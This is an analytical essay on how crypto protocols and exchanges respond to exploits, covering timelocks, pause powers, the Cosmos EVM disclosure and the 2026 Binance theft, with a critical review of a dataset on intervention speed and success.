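Proposal 117 replaced the software that gave Compound its market prices. Three firms had audited the new software, but Rekt's *Compound Errors* points out that someone changed the code 26 days after the last audit report, which was dated 1 April 2022. The new software treated deposits of ether like deposits of any other token, although Compound handled ether with a different kind of contract. When the upgrade took effect on 30 August, requests for the price of ether failed, and so did every transaction that depended on them.

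This froze a market worth about $800 million. Gilbert reports in *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug* that depositors could not withdraw their ether and nobody could liquidate bad loans. The fix only required restoring the old price feed. A contributor proposed this the same day, but it took a week. Borrowers could add collateral and repay their debts in the meantime, and Leshner said no funds seemed to be at immediate risk. But if ether's price had fallen sharply, lenders would have been exposed to loans that nobody could liquidate. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin also warned borrowers that they might face instant liquidation when the market reopened.

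Compound's timelock is supposed to give users time to leave before a change they dislike, but in August 2022 it kept them in by delaying a repair. Both faulty upgrades had been public for at least a week before taking effect, and nobody had caught the errors in that time. The timelock also gave Compound's members two days to bargain over Proposal 289 in 2024, when $24 million was at stake. More than twice that sum was released in tokens during the 2021 wait, although some recipients gave them back. Three incidents at one protocol can't settle whether the delay was worth having, especially since nobody knows what thieves would have tried without it.

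### What a public queue tells attackers

Queuing a repair also reveals the flaw it is meant to fix, because anyone can compare the queued code with the old code and work out what was wrong. If the flaw was secret until then, an attacker has the whole delay to exploit it. A protocol with a timelock and no suitable pause may therefore be unable to repair a secret flaw without first making it public.

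Compound avoided this problem once, in February 2022, when a flaw in the way its contracts interacted with TUSD, a dollar-pegged token, threatened a market worth $88 million. OpenZeppelin says TUSD's issuer fixed the flaw privately in its own contract, so Compound did not have to queue a fix. Nobody lost money, and the public explanation came afterwards. Few protocols can count on an outside company being able to fix their problem.

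Harmless changes can also help attackers. Sonne Finance was a lending protocol built from Compound's code, which had a known weakness in new, empty markets. The code calculated the value of each deposit token by dividing the market's total holdings by the number of deposit tokens in existence. In an empty market, an attacker could make a tiny deposit and then donate a large sum to the market, so that the deposit counted as valuable collateral. They could then borrow other people's assets against it and use a rounding error to take back the donation.

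The attack worked only if the market accepted deposits as collateral. Sonne had previously protected itself by only slowly raising the share of a deposit's value that users could borrow against. In May 2024 its voters unanimously approved a market for a token called VELO. The team queued the creation of the market and the collateral setting as separate transactions, each with a two-day delay. Halborn, a security firm, explains that the team had also let anyone execute these transactions after the delay.

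The attacker executed the steps as soon as the timelock allowed, before anyone had put an ordinary deposit into the market, and took about $20 million. Sonne's team noticed around 25 minutes later and could do little except pause what was left. By then a volunteer had saved another $6.5 million by depositing about $100 worth of VELO, so the market was no longer empty enough to exploit. Unchained reports that Sonne did not allow open execution on Base, a second network where it operated, and the attacker did not rob it there.

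A veto holder checking Sonne's queue would have found two changes that voters wanted. The danger came from the gap between the steps and from who controlled it, and because of the delay, the attacker knew two days ahead when the gap would open. Rekt's *Sonne Finance* summarises the engineer Daniel Von Fange's recommendation to execute steps in a single transaction if they are safe only in a certain order. Compound's governance already does this with the instructions in a proposal. Letting only insiders execute changes would also have stopped this attacker, but it would have let them withhold a change that voters had approved.

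### The Cosmos EVM flaw

In the thefts of August 2026, the delay that mattered was the time needed to upgrade whole blockchains. Cosmos is a family of more than 115 public blockchains built from shared software. One shared component, Cosmos EVM, lets them run programs written for Ethereum. An arithmetic error in it could make an account's balance fall below zero and wrap around to an enormous number. A thief could send that false balance to a victim's account, which made the victim's balance wrap around too, and end up with the victim's tokens.

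Cosmos Labs, the company that maintains the software, heard about the flaw almost four months before the first theft. The sequence below combines accounts from The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026), The Hacker News (2026) and Rekt's *Mantra* (2026), with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April | A researcher reports the flaw. Testers fail to reproduce it on a typical live configuration and conclude that funds are safe. |
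| 15 May | Cosmos Labs adds a fix to its public code without announcing the danger. |
| 27 July | An independent researcher publishes a description of the attack. |
| 13 August | By this date Cosmos Labs has confirmed that the flaw affects every chain using the component. |
| 19 August, 23:01 | Cosmos Labs releases the fix publicly. The notes mention only "important security fixes". |
| 20 August, 07:16 | A developer at another chain, Push Chain, publicly describes the flaw and how to exploit it. |
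| 20 August, 19:06 | A thief makes the first theft, from a chain called MANTRA. |
| 20 August, 23:13 | MANTRA halts. |
| 21 August, 03:36 | Cosmos Labs sends its first private warning, which recommends upgrading. |
| 22 August | Thieves rob two more chains, TAC and KiiChain. Cosmos Labs starts advising chains to halt. |
| 25 August | Cosmos Labs publicly urges unpatched chains to halt. |

Thieves exploited the flaw on six chains and sold the stolen tokens for about $5.7 million. Cosmos Labs helped thirteen other chains patch or halt before anyone attacked them.

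Cosmos Labs went against its own policy when it decided to release the fix publicly. In its *Bug Bounty Program*, the company had promised private distribution or other emergency measures before any disclosure if a flaw posed an immediate or network-wide risk. But the fix had been in public code since May and nobody was known to have exploited the flaw, so the team judged it safe to continue without raising an alarm. It had quietly patched 37 vulnerabilities this way in thirteen months.

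The release started a race between the chains, which had to install the fix, and any thief, who needed only to write one working attack. The chains were at a disadvantage because the fix changed how the software calculated balances, so a chain's validators had to install it together or they would disagree about who owned what. MANTRA, which has 38 independent validators, had about 20 hours. It argued that this was too little time to assess, build, test and coordinate the upgrade, particularly when nobody had told it what the fix was for.

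It isn't clear which disclosure helped the thief. MANTRA found that someone had funded the attacking wallet almost four hours before the Push Chain developer's post, which makes that post an unlikely starting point. The funding came roughly four hours after the release, so the thief may have been studying the fix, but could just as easily have worked from the description published in July.

KiiChain's team blamed Cosmos Labs for not telling chains to stop, arguing in its report that a patch takes days to roll out, while "a halt takes minutes". Cosmos Labs later accepted much of this in an advisory, which told operators who could not upgrade immediately to halt and not to attempt an upgrade through a governance vote. A halt order on 19 August would probably have protected the chains that obeyed it. But it would also have alerted thieves to any chains that missed it, and Cosmos Labs had no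 complete list of the networks using its software, eleven of which it discovered only during the response.

### Quick to stop, slow to change

Protocols usually deal with this conflict by letting a few people stop the system quickly while making changes and restarts slow. Compound's 2019 pause guardian is an early example. It makes sense to require less agreement for a stop than for a change, because a mistaken stop usually interrupts service for some hours, while a malicious change can lose users everything they have deposited. Someone who steals a guardian's keys can disrupt the protocol but cannot change it.

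Stellar, a payments blockchain, handled a fault this way in October 2025. New software had been corrupting stored records for 35 days before the Stellar Development Foundation noticed on 9 October. According to the foundation's *Addressing state archival inconsistencies*, the leading validators first agreed to pause the process causing the damage. The next day they installed a patch that blocked any transaction touching a corrupted record. The network kept running for everyone else, which gave the foundation time to assess the damage and put a permanent repair to a vote. The foundation's *State archival issue post-mortem* reports that 478 records were corrupted and that the issue was fully resolved on 23 October.

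The Stellar fault suited this approach because validators could isolate the corrupted records and few users needed them urgently. Compound's rewards were harder to isolate. A switch to pause rewards could have kept most of the 195,000 COMP from leaving during the wait, but it would have broken the outside services that claimed rewards automatically. Whoever held the switch would have had to decide within minutes whether that was acceptable, and voters still disagreed about it after having a week to think.

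Stopping liquidations is riskier, because a lending protocol relies on them to stay solvent. When the ether market froze, borrowers spent a week exposed to price changes and faced possible sudden liquidation when it restarted. A guardian who paused liquidations at Compound by mistake would create a similar problem, since lifting the pause takes the ordinary week. The slow restart stops a guardian from switching functions on and off for profit, but it also prolongs the harm from an honest mistake, and a guardian who knows this may hesitate to pause.

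Stopping a system does not help with some faults. The ether market in 2022 had already stopped, and only new code could restart it. Scroll, a layer-2 network, had the same problem in August 2025, when a bug kept it from producing the mathematical proofs it needs to settle transactions on Ethereum. Withdrawals slowed but nobody's money was in danger, so a pause would only have added to the disruption. A pause power is also useless if it has expired, as some had at Balancer, an exchange protocol, before thieves attacked.

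Even when a stop works, somebody eventually has to change the code. MANTRA's engineers had a first repair ready about three hours after the halt, but the chain stayed down for about 30 hours while they prepared and coordinated the final upgrade. All users had to wait, although the thief had taken tokens from only two accounts, neither belonging to an ordinary user.

### Faster routes for urgent repairs

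After Compound's 2021 error, the Tally Newsletter suggested a fast-track vote with a much shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. Such a vote would keep the decision with token holders but give them less time to notice and understand the change. It would also rely on the threshold being hard to reach dishonestly, and at Beanstalk an attacker reached a two-thirds threshold with borrowed votes.

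A safer version lets the fast route change only a few settings and not the code. Aave lets automated services adjust some of its risk settings without a separate vote on each change. Chaos Labs, a risk-management firm that ran some of these services, said they had made thousands of updates safely when it answered questions about one that went wrong. In its *Post-Mortem* on an update that misstated the exchange rate of wstETH, a form of ether that earns interest, the firm accepts responsibility for running the service that produced the update. Voters who approve such a service are trusting its limits to contain its mistakes, because nobody reviews each update in public before it takes effect.

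Voters can also approve an emergency action in advance and let a small group decide when to use it. Compound did this after it had paused liquidations of loans backed by rsETH, another token based on ether. The proposal that lifted the pause, as Compound describes it, installed a price feed with several modes. In one mode, meant for when market data is no longer trustworthy, the multisig sets a fixed price. It can switch modes with no waiting period. Voters could examine this power before granting it, but they can't review the price the multisig chooses before it takes effect, and a low enough price could push borrowers into liquidation. The seriousness of this risk depends on whether the keyholders are independent of the people who would gain.

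Replacing code immediately requires broader trust. Scroll's security council itself installed the repair for the proof failure, and Scroll Security Council's *[Security Council Report] Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08* (2025) explained the bug and the response afterwards. The council could act in less time than it would have taken to get a vote under way. Later public review can expose a bad decision and lead voters to replace the members, but it can't return money that a malicious upgrade has already taken. An account that can install a repair immediately can install almost any other code just as quickly, so if a council can bypass the timelock, users have to rely on the council to protect them.

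A private patch lets defenders prepare without informing attackers. Cosmos Labs had distributed one for an earlier flaw in the same component, which let a program spend the same tokens repeatedly within one transaction. Averlon's *GHSA-54gx-3cgr-7mfm* lists fifteen chains that ran the faulty code, six of which had not enabled the affected feature. Eight of the other nine switched the feature off in time, but thieves exploited the ninth before it was protected. The private patch came later, and much of the protection came from switching the feature off. No switch of this kind fully removed the August flaw.

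Cosmos Labs has since begun distributing all security patches privately first. Under the policy it had published by October 2026, it sends each fix, with a full explanation, to approved development teams and major exchanges. It then waits at least ten days before making a critical fix public, compared with the 20 hours that MANTRA had. If someone is already exploiting a flaw, Cosmos Labs sets aside this schedule and handles the flaw as an emergency.

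Most of the people who run a chain cannot examine the fix before installing it, because development teams may give validators a finished program but must not show them the source code until the public release. Validators can refuse to run the program, but they have to take the developers' word for what it does. The teams and exchanges with access also learn how to attack any chain that has not yet upgraded, and some of them trade or hold the tokens at risk. Chains without access get no private warning, so they can start responding only when the details are published and attackers can read them too.

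## How quick and how successful are human-triggered stops across the whole record?

Keyholders typically stop an attack about half an hour after the first alert, councils take 60 to 90 minutes, and token votes take days or weeks. These medians, which Elem and Talmon found in 52 cases with good records, support the usual practice of letting a few people stop a protocol quickly. But they leave out the time before anyone noticed the attack, which can be the longest part of the delay. The evidence on how much money the stops save is much weaker.

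### How the researchers chose their cases

The 705 incidents that Elem and Talmon studied caused losses of $78.8 billion, most of which no emergency stop could have prevented. Ten collapses, including those of the exchange FTX and the cryptocurrency Terra, account for $61.8 billion. Another 94 incidents, such as phishing and frauds by a project's own founders, account for $7.4 billion. That leaves 601 technical exploits, with losses of $9.60 billion, that somebody could in theory have interrupted. Some of the protocols involved had no emergency mechanism, so better use of existing pauses could have saved at most that amount.

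People intervened in 130 of the 601 cases, or about one in five. Those 130 account for $7.51 billion, an average of $58 million each, compared with an average of about $4 million for the other 471. Either people intervene mainly in large thefts, or interventions in small ones rarely leave a record that researchers can find. In slides for a talk on the paper, Elem and Talmon suggest that people hold back partly because triggering a stop leaves their signature on the public record, while doing nothing lets them plausibly deny responsibility.

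The researchers then selected the 52 cases whose timing, decision-makers and outcome they could verify, mostly from official post-mortems and forum discussions. According to Elem's project website, the Legitimate Intervention Framework, successful interventions are more likely to become public than failed ones, and many response times are inferred from blockchain timestamps. The 52 cases also come only from the minority of incidents in which anybody intervened, so their success rates can't predict the outcome of the next attack.

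### Sorting stops by scope and authority

Elem and Talmon's five levels of scope and three kinds of authority (who can trigger a stop) form a grid of fifteen cells. The examples below are theirs. Gnosis Chain, Sonic and Sui are blockchains, Poly Network is a bridge, and the other unfamiliar names are protocols.

| Scope | Keyholders | Council | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | BNB Chain halts, 2022 | Poly Network's validators respond to a theft, 2021 | Ethereum reverses The DAO theft, 2016 |
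| One asset | Tether, the issuer of USDT, freezes tokens | A board stops major tokens leaving Gnosis Chain, 2025 | Yearn's voters approve the destruction of stolen tokens, 2025 |
| One protocol | Balancer pauses some of its pools, 2025 | Aave's guardians can pause the whole protocol | MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, since retired |
| One feature | Fei stops new loans, 2022 | Aave's guardians can pause a single market | MakerDAO's voters restrict a dollar exchange facility, 2023 |
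| One account | Sonic freezes an attacker's addresses, 2025 | StakeWise takes back stolen tokens, 2025 | Sui's validators vote to recover stolen money, 2025 |

Lower rows affect fewer bystanders but require better tools and firmer evidence about who did what.

Some incidents are hard to classify. The validators who halted BNB Chain count as keyholders, but those who froze stolen money on Sui count as a council, and the later decision about the same money counts as a vote. The groups are so small that reclassifying one incident can noticeably change the results.

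### What they found

| Authority | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Councils | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Votes | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

"Success" is the share of the threatened money that an intervention saved, averaged over the cases in each group. Votes are the slowest method and have the highest average success, but the paper says this reflects legitimacy and recovery more than speed. The slides describe the five votes as a mixture of recoveries and hybrid responses. On Sui, validators stopped the thief from moving $162 million by freezing it within the network before anyone voted on returning it to its owners. The vote then gave the recovery a mandate.

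The vote average is also very sensitive to individual cases. The five cases scored 100, 73, 100, 66 and 100 percent. Adding a sixth with a score of zero would reduce the average to 73.2 percent, the figure Elem and Talmon gave for six cases before they revised their categories. The revision sensibly removed pauses that nobody had voted on, including one at the linked lending protocols Alpha Homora and Iron Bank, where the core team had acted. But an average that changes by nearly fifteen points after such a correction is weak evidence.

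The comparison between keyholders and councils has a similar problem. According to chart notes in the Legitimate Intervention Framework, most interventions saved either more than 80 percent of the money or less than 20 percent. If one of the nine councils had failed completely rather than succeeded completely, the council average would have dropped by eleven percentage points. Two such failures would have erased the councils' lead. The two groups may also have faced different attacks, so the figures don't show that a council would have done better in the keyholders' cases.

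An average over cases also gives a $1 million theft the same weight as a $500 million one. Councils saved the most money, $0.88 billion, followed by keyholders with $0.55 billion and votes with $0.17 billion. Elem and Talmon nevertheless write that keyholders dominate in value protected. In a chart caption, they also call keyholders more reliable than councils at halting exploits, although keyholders have a lower success rate.

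A few incidents may explain most of these totals. The Sui recovery would account for nearly all of the $0.17 billion for votes. The researchers also class Poly Network under councils, and the thief in that case returned $611 million. If the $0.88 billion for councils includes that sum, it accounts for most of their lead.

Elem and Talmon conclude that narrow stops contained attacks about as well as broad ones and disrupted fewer people. Narrow stops disrupt fewer people almost by definition, since freezing one account leaves everyone else free to carry on. The finding about containment rests on very few cases. The nine council interventions are spread over five scopes, or about two per scope, and the project reports inconsistent success rates. For councils acting on single accounts, the rate is 78 percent in the chart notes and 92 percent in the Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Executive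 Summary*. For keyholders pausing whole protocols, the rates are 45 and 33 percent. The data give no reason to think narrow stops are worse, but they can't establish that the two are equally effective.

### The time before anyone notices

Elem and Talmon measure "time-to-detect", from the first credible alert to the moment someone triggers a response, and "time-to-contain", from detection until the pause, freeze or halt takes effect. Neither interval includes the time before the alert. An attack that ran unnoticed for six days, as the 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge did, would therefore count as a 30-minute response if a keyholder stopped it 30 minutes after the alert.

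An older survey, *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (2022), measured response times from the attack itself. It covers incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain from April 2018 to April 2022. Of 183 victims, 87 had an emergency pause. Only one used it within the first hour. Another 24 paused within six hours, 11 more within twelve, 7 more within a day and 8 more within two days. The remaining 36 had not paused after two days.

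Among the 51 protocols that did pause, the median time to pause was therefore between six and twelve hours, at least twelve times the keyholders' 30 minutes. Of all 87 that could have paused, more than half took over a day or did not pause within two days. The missing time before detection can't explain the whole gap, because the survey ends in early 2022, before many protocols had bought round-the-clock monitoring. It also includes victims who responded badly as well as those who documented a good response. The survey is still the better guide to how long an attacker had in those years.

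The survey also tested which defences went with smaller losses. Losses were smaller when victims reacted faster and disclosed the attack, but there was no strong evidence that an audit or an available pause reduced them (p = 0.21). The sample was small, so the test could have missed a real benefit. Still, the result fits the record of pauses, since 36 of the 87 protocols that had one got little or no benefit from it in the first two days.

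People sometimes had a chance to act even before the theft. In 103 of the attacks (56 percent), the attacker put a hostile contract on the blockchain and used it in a later transaction, so anyone could have examined the contract in between. For attacks on a protocol's design, the gap averaged about an hour. At the time, the researchers knew of no tool that could analyse such a contract and respond before the attacker used it.

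More recent figures suggest that thieves still often have a head start. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) covers 255 thefts worth $4.04 billion. It found that stolen funds moved before the theft was publicly reported in about 76 percent of cases, once after only two seconds. Victims eventually got back about 7 percent. Global Ledger sells software for tracing stolen funds. A team can also know about an attack before it tells the public, so these are not detection times. Global Ledger's report on the first half of 2026 found that the time to public disclosure had fallen by 52.4 percent.

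### Has the success rate improved?

The forum post that announced the dataset, *Legitimate Overrides*, claims that the success rate of interventions rose from 10.9 percent in 2024 to 82.5 percent in 2025. If true, this would make most of the older record obsolete.

The same two percentages appear on the project website with a different meaning. There, 82.5 percent is the average share of losses that people prevented by intervening within 60 minutes (the "golden hour"), and 10.9 percent is the share they prevented by intervening after more than 24 hours. Another chart note uses the same figures for "early" and "recent" interventions. An effect of speed and a change over one year are very unlikely to match to the decimal place, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong. The 10.9 percent figure for slow interventions also fits poorly with the paper's own 87.8 percent success rate for votes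 that took days or weeks. Quick stops very likely save more money than slow ones, but these percentages are poor evidence of how much more.

The forum post also states that people attempted to protect 80.6 percent of the money at risk and recovered 26.5 percent, leaving "a $7.7B delta". The subtraction is wrong. With $9.60 billion at risk, the calculation is:

- attempted: 0.806 × 9.60 = $7.74 billion
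- recovered: 0.265 × 9.60 = $2.54 billion
- difference: $5.20 billion

People tried to protect $7.7 billion in total and saved $2.51 billion, a shortfall of about $5.2 billion. The website's "opportunity gap" of $7.09 billion is larger because it is the difference between the amount saved and the full $9.60 billion, which includes cases where nobody intervened.

The recovery rate of about 26 percent depends on what the $9.60 billion represents. Elem and Talmon sometimes call it losses and sometimes money at risk. If it is money that victims actually lost, the $2.51 billion that people saved should be added to the total, which lowers the rate to about 21 percent.

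Other figures conflict too. The Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Mechanisms of Intervention* lists 157 successful overrides, but the project documents only 137 interventions, 130 in attacks and seven precautionary. Keyholders succeed in 38 percent of the paper's 52 cases, but the website gives their success rate as 67.6 percent in the full set of 130, and elsewhere gives the same figure for all interventions together. The project's *Legitimate Overrides* page attributes 40 percent of all losses to the ten largest incidents and 80 percent to the top 1.4 percent, even though 1.4 percent of the 705 incidents is also about ten.

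The researchers deserve credit for publishing their data and inviting corrections. For now, the most dependable findings are that people intervened in a minority of cases, stops by a few keyholders were faster than stops that required a vote, and most of the money was not saved. The forum post's account of rapid improvement needs to be checked with a new count before anyone relies on it.

### A few thefts account for most of the losses

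Fewer than 50 of the 601 exploits caused about 80 percent of the losses. Elem and Talmon conclude that the losses follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but make up most of the total. In its standard form, the probability density at a loss of size x is proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α makes huge losses more likely. Elem and Talmon estimate α at about 1.33.

Elem and Talmon checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the fitted one. The gap was 0.150, with a p-value below 0.001. They treat this as confirmation, but a low p-value in this test normally indicates a poor fit, because the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the losses followed the fitted curve. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend rejecting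 a power law unless the p-value is above 0.1. By that rule, the result counts strongly against Elem and Talmon's claim.

The exponent of 1.33 is also hard to interpret. According to the slides, a value between 1 and 2 gives losses a finite average and an infinite variance. That is true if the exponent describes how quickly the share of incidents above a given size falls. Clauset and colleagues use the exponent of the density instead, which would be 2.33 for the same curve. If 1.33 is the density exponent, the average loss is infinite, so the expected cost has no finite value unless the calculation caps each loss at the amount the protocol holds.

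Whether or not losses follow a power law, a few dozen thefts account for most of the damage, so an emergency power is worth having mainly if it works against the largest ones. A high success rate across many small incidents would be weak evidence that it does.

### What is the power to stop worth?

Elem and Talmon weigh speed against the cost of trusting a few people with this power. For each possible arrangement, they calculate

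expected cost = standing cost + Σ probability × (containment time × damage per hour + disruption)

The sum is over the different kinds of attack. Standing cost is the loss from having the emergency power, even if nobody uses it, because users may value a protocol less if someone can interfere with it. Disruption is the harm a stop does to everyone else. The best arrangement has the lowest total.

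One of the formula's two doubtful terms is disruption, which it treats as a single shock that does not grow with time, on the grounds that a three-hour pause does not affect three times as much activity as a one-hour pause. That may be reasonable for short stops, but it fits poorly with the week-long freeze of Compound's ether market, during which borrowers remained exposed to price changes.

Standing cost is even harder to measure. Elem and Talmon define it as the protocol's market value, times a discount rate, times one minus the average sentiment towards the emergency power, which is scored from −1 to 1. To measure sentiment, they ran software that scores the tone of a text on 271 posts, 148 of them from general discussions on Twitter. The average was +0.028, which lowers the standing cost by less than 3 percent. They count this as support for the prediction that approval makes an emergency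 power less costly. But that relationship is built into the formula, and the tone of a post isn't a measure of how much less anyone would pay for the protocol's tokens. The forum post includes a request for readers' views on how to measure this cost and what discount rate to use.

The formula still helps show which assumptions matter. This example uses invented inputs, with amounts in millions of dollars. A protocol has a 0.1 probability of being attacked in a given year. A slow attack causes 5 in damage per hour until someone stops it, and the stop itself causes 2 in disruption. If a council has a fixed annual cost of 4 and takes 1.5 hours to stop the attack, the expected cost is 4 + 0.1 × (1.5 × 5 + 2) = 4.95. A fast attack takes only 12 minutes to steal 50, which is everything the thief can reach.

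| | Keyholders | Council | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing cost | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Containment time | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 72 hours |
| Loss in a slow attack | 2.5 | 7.5 | 360 |
| **Expected cost, slow attack** | **8.45** | **4.95** | **36.2** |
| Loss in a fast attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Expected cost, fast attack** | **13.2** | **9.2** | **5.2** |

The council is the cheapest option against the slow attack. Keyholders would stop the theft an hour sooner, but with a 0.1 probability of attack, this saves only an expected 0.5, while their standing cost is 4 higher. They would be the better choice only if the thief could take more than 40 an hour.

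The vote does badly because the formula lets the thief keep stealing for three days, up to a total of 360. If the thief could reach only 50 in the slow attack too, the vote's expected cost would be 5.2, barely more than the council's. A protocol's size therefore matters as much as the speed of its responders, and a small protocol may have little reason to give anyone emergency powers.

In the fast attack, the vote goes from the most expensive option to the cheapest. All the money is gone before even the keyholders can act, so the power to pause prevents no loss, and the three totals differ only by their standing costs. The formula has to be adjusted to show this, because it multiplies damage by time without limiting the loss.

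Real protocols face both fast and slow attacks. In this example, if a slow thief can take the full 360, a council is worth its standing cost when more than about 11 percent of attacks are slow. If no thief can take more than 50, the council is worth its cost only when more than 94 percent are slow.

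## Why did pauses contain some live attacks and miss others?

A pause prevents a theft only if the attacker still needs another transaction and the pause blocks it. Once the assets are stolen, defenders can only try to stop the thief from getting away with them, for example by freezing them or halting the blockchain that holds them. Defenders used both kinds of response when about $6.3 billion was stolen from the exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance needed almost four hours to stop the theft, but two companies that issue tokens froze more than $2 billion of the proceeds within about an hour of the alarm.

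Attacks on the protocols KelpDAO, Balancer and Venus were much smaller, but their outcomes differed in ways that help explain what happened at Binance.

| Victim | First effective stop | Gone by then | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | Token freezes, about 56 minutes after the first theft | Most of $6.3 billion | About $2.85 billion, frozen but not necessarily returned |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | Pause, after 46 minutes | About $292 million | About $100 million that the thief tried to take next |
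| Balancer, November 2025 | Pause of newer pools only | More than $100 million over the whole attack | The newer pools |
| Venus, September 2025 | Pause, after about 20 minutes | About $13 million | The stolen assets, recovered the same day |

### How Binance lost control of a wallet

Binance is a company that holds its customers' assets itself, so it could respond without a governance vote. To pay withdrawals quickly, it keeps some assets in internet-connected accounts called hot wallets. Its software signs payments from these wallets around the clock without human approval.

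Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) summarises Binance's post-mortem. The attackers broke into engineers' computers, in one case through a fake job interview, and used an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers. On 29 October they installed a malicious script on the company's systems and used it to send transactions to the signing service, which approved them. The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies involvement.

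The timeline below adds blockchain records collected in Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026). The times of the response come from Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026) and Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | Binance's wallets start sending assets to the attacker, beginning with 233 million XRP in four minutes. |
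| 20:20 | The attacker gains control of Binance's largest Ethereum hot wallet. |
| 20:24 | One transaction takes about $2.53 billion from that wallet. |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a security researcher, contacts Tether. |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971 million USDT. |
| 21:04 | Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, freezes 823 million of it. |
| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledges a "potential security issue". |
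| 23:56 | The attacker makes the last unauthorised transfer, of 2,962 ether. |
| 00:10 | Binance finishes revoking the attacker's control of one of the wallets. |

Each early transfer was an ordinary payment that needed Binance's signature. Shutting down the signing service would have ended the theft, and Binance had about fifteen minutes to do it before the attacker found a way to continue without new signatures.

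The largest Ethereum wallet held 64 different assets, so emptying it with ordinary payments would have taken 64 signatures. The attacker avoided this by using EIP-7702, a feature introduced in May 2025 that lets an Ethereum account sign an authorisation putting it under a program's control. This is useful for jobs such as bundling ten payments into one. The authorisation must include the number of the account's next transaction. Binance's wallet was so busy that the attacker couldn't predict this number, so they obtained signatures on fifty authorisations with consecutive numbers and submitted them together, and the thirty-fifth matched.

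From then on, the attacker could move anything in the wallet without another signature from Binance's systems. Just under three and a half minutes later, a single transaction took 167,000 ether and 63 other tokens, leaving one ether behind. No person could realistically have noticed the authorisation, understood it and cancelled it in that time.

Binance noticed the abnormal transfers and suspended withdrawals, but the attacker's program moved money directly on the blockchain, without using Binance's withdrawal system. Replacing the wallet's keys would not have helped either, because an authorisation lasts until the account signs a new one to cancel it.

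Binance's protection against key theft slowed the cancellation. The company had distributed the signing process so that it did not depend on one private key, so nobody held a key that could immediately cancel the authorisation. Staff had to develop a procedure during the attack, and the cancellation came nearly four hours after the attacker gained control of the wallet.

The attacker used that time to take more. The wallet also had authority over a second account, from which the attacker moved 780 million USDC and then another 43 million. Meanwhile, Binance's routine operations kept sending assets to the compromised wallet. A rehearsed way to cancel an authorisation might have prevented some of these losses, though not the $2.53 billion taken in one transaction.

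### What monitoring could see

The attacker spent about 37 hours preparing on public blockchains. Donnelly found that the last rehearsal was four hours before the theft and used the same code as the theft. But the attacker rehearsed on their own wallets with a few dollars at a time, so an observer would have had little reason to connect the code to Binance.

The security firm Blockaid raised an alert less than two minutes after the $2.53 billion transaction, according to FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese translation of the firm's report. The first thefts had started about 20 minutes earlier. The alert could help protect other wallets and trace the money, but it came too late for the wallet that had lost the most.

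Blockaid's software then took 11 minutes to identify the use of EIP-7702 and flag the wallet's private key as leaked. The key probably had not leaked. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, reports no evidence of a leak, and the later post-mortem describes attackers who reached the signing service instead. Replacing the key, the obvious emergency response to a leak, would have left the attackers' authorisation in place.

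### Freezing the stolen tokens

Tether and Circle can block any address that holds their tokens, so they could act without access to Binance's systems. Monahan, a member of the security research group SEAL, contacted Tether about 23 minutes before its first freeze. Both companies froze tokens before Binance publicly acknowledged a problem. Waiting for the victim to confirm the theft publicly would have given the attacker at least ten more minutes to move the money.

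Circle froze 823 million USDC, the same amount taken from the second Binance account, so the freeze seems to have caught all of it. The attacker had left the tokens at the address that first received them. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* found frozen USDT at that address too, but found that the attacker had already moved the stolen ether to a new one. Moving the ether was less urgent because no issuer can freeze it.

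In one series of trades, the attacker exchanged $325 million of the USDT for ether worth about $285 million, according to *Binance's $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026). The attacker gave up $40 million, or about 12 percent, to put this money beyond the reach of a freeze. The two largest thefts of ether had brought in about 195,000 ether, but the attacker later held more than 420,000, according to Novaknown, which cites the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs. Trades of USDT for ether probably account for part of the increase.

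The size of the theft helped the issuers, because a thief can easily sell a few million dollars of USDT, but selling a billion would overwhelm the available buyers and drive down the price. Smaller thefts can leave defenders much less time. In the fastest case that Global Ledger recorded in the first half of 2025, the last of the money reached an exchange or a mixing service in 2 minutes and 57 seconds. The fastest case in the second half took almost three times as long, which Global Ledger attributes partly to the larger amount stolen.

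An issuer also has to decide to act. After thieves robbed the exchange protocol Drift in April 2026, $232 million in stolen USDC moved from Solana to Ethereum over six hours through Circle's own transfer service. Circle froze none of it during that time, according to *Circle Had 6 Hours to Freeze $285M in Stolen USDC* (Noda, 2026). The company had the same technical power in both cases, and far more time to use it after the Drift theft.

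### Reconciling the Binance totals

Published totals for the theft differ by more than $100 million, and estimates of the share that was frozen range from about 42 to 48 percent.

| Estimate | Stolen | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, 30 October | $6.3 billion | $3 billion | 48% |
| TRM Labs | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | 42% |
| Binance, 3 November | $6.34 billion | $2.85 billion | 45% |
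| Elliptic | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | 44% |

The TRM figures come from TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026). The figures from Elliptic, another analytics firm, appear in Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

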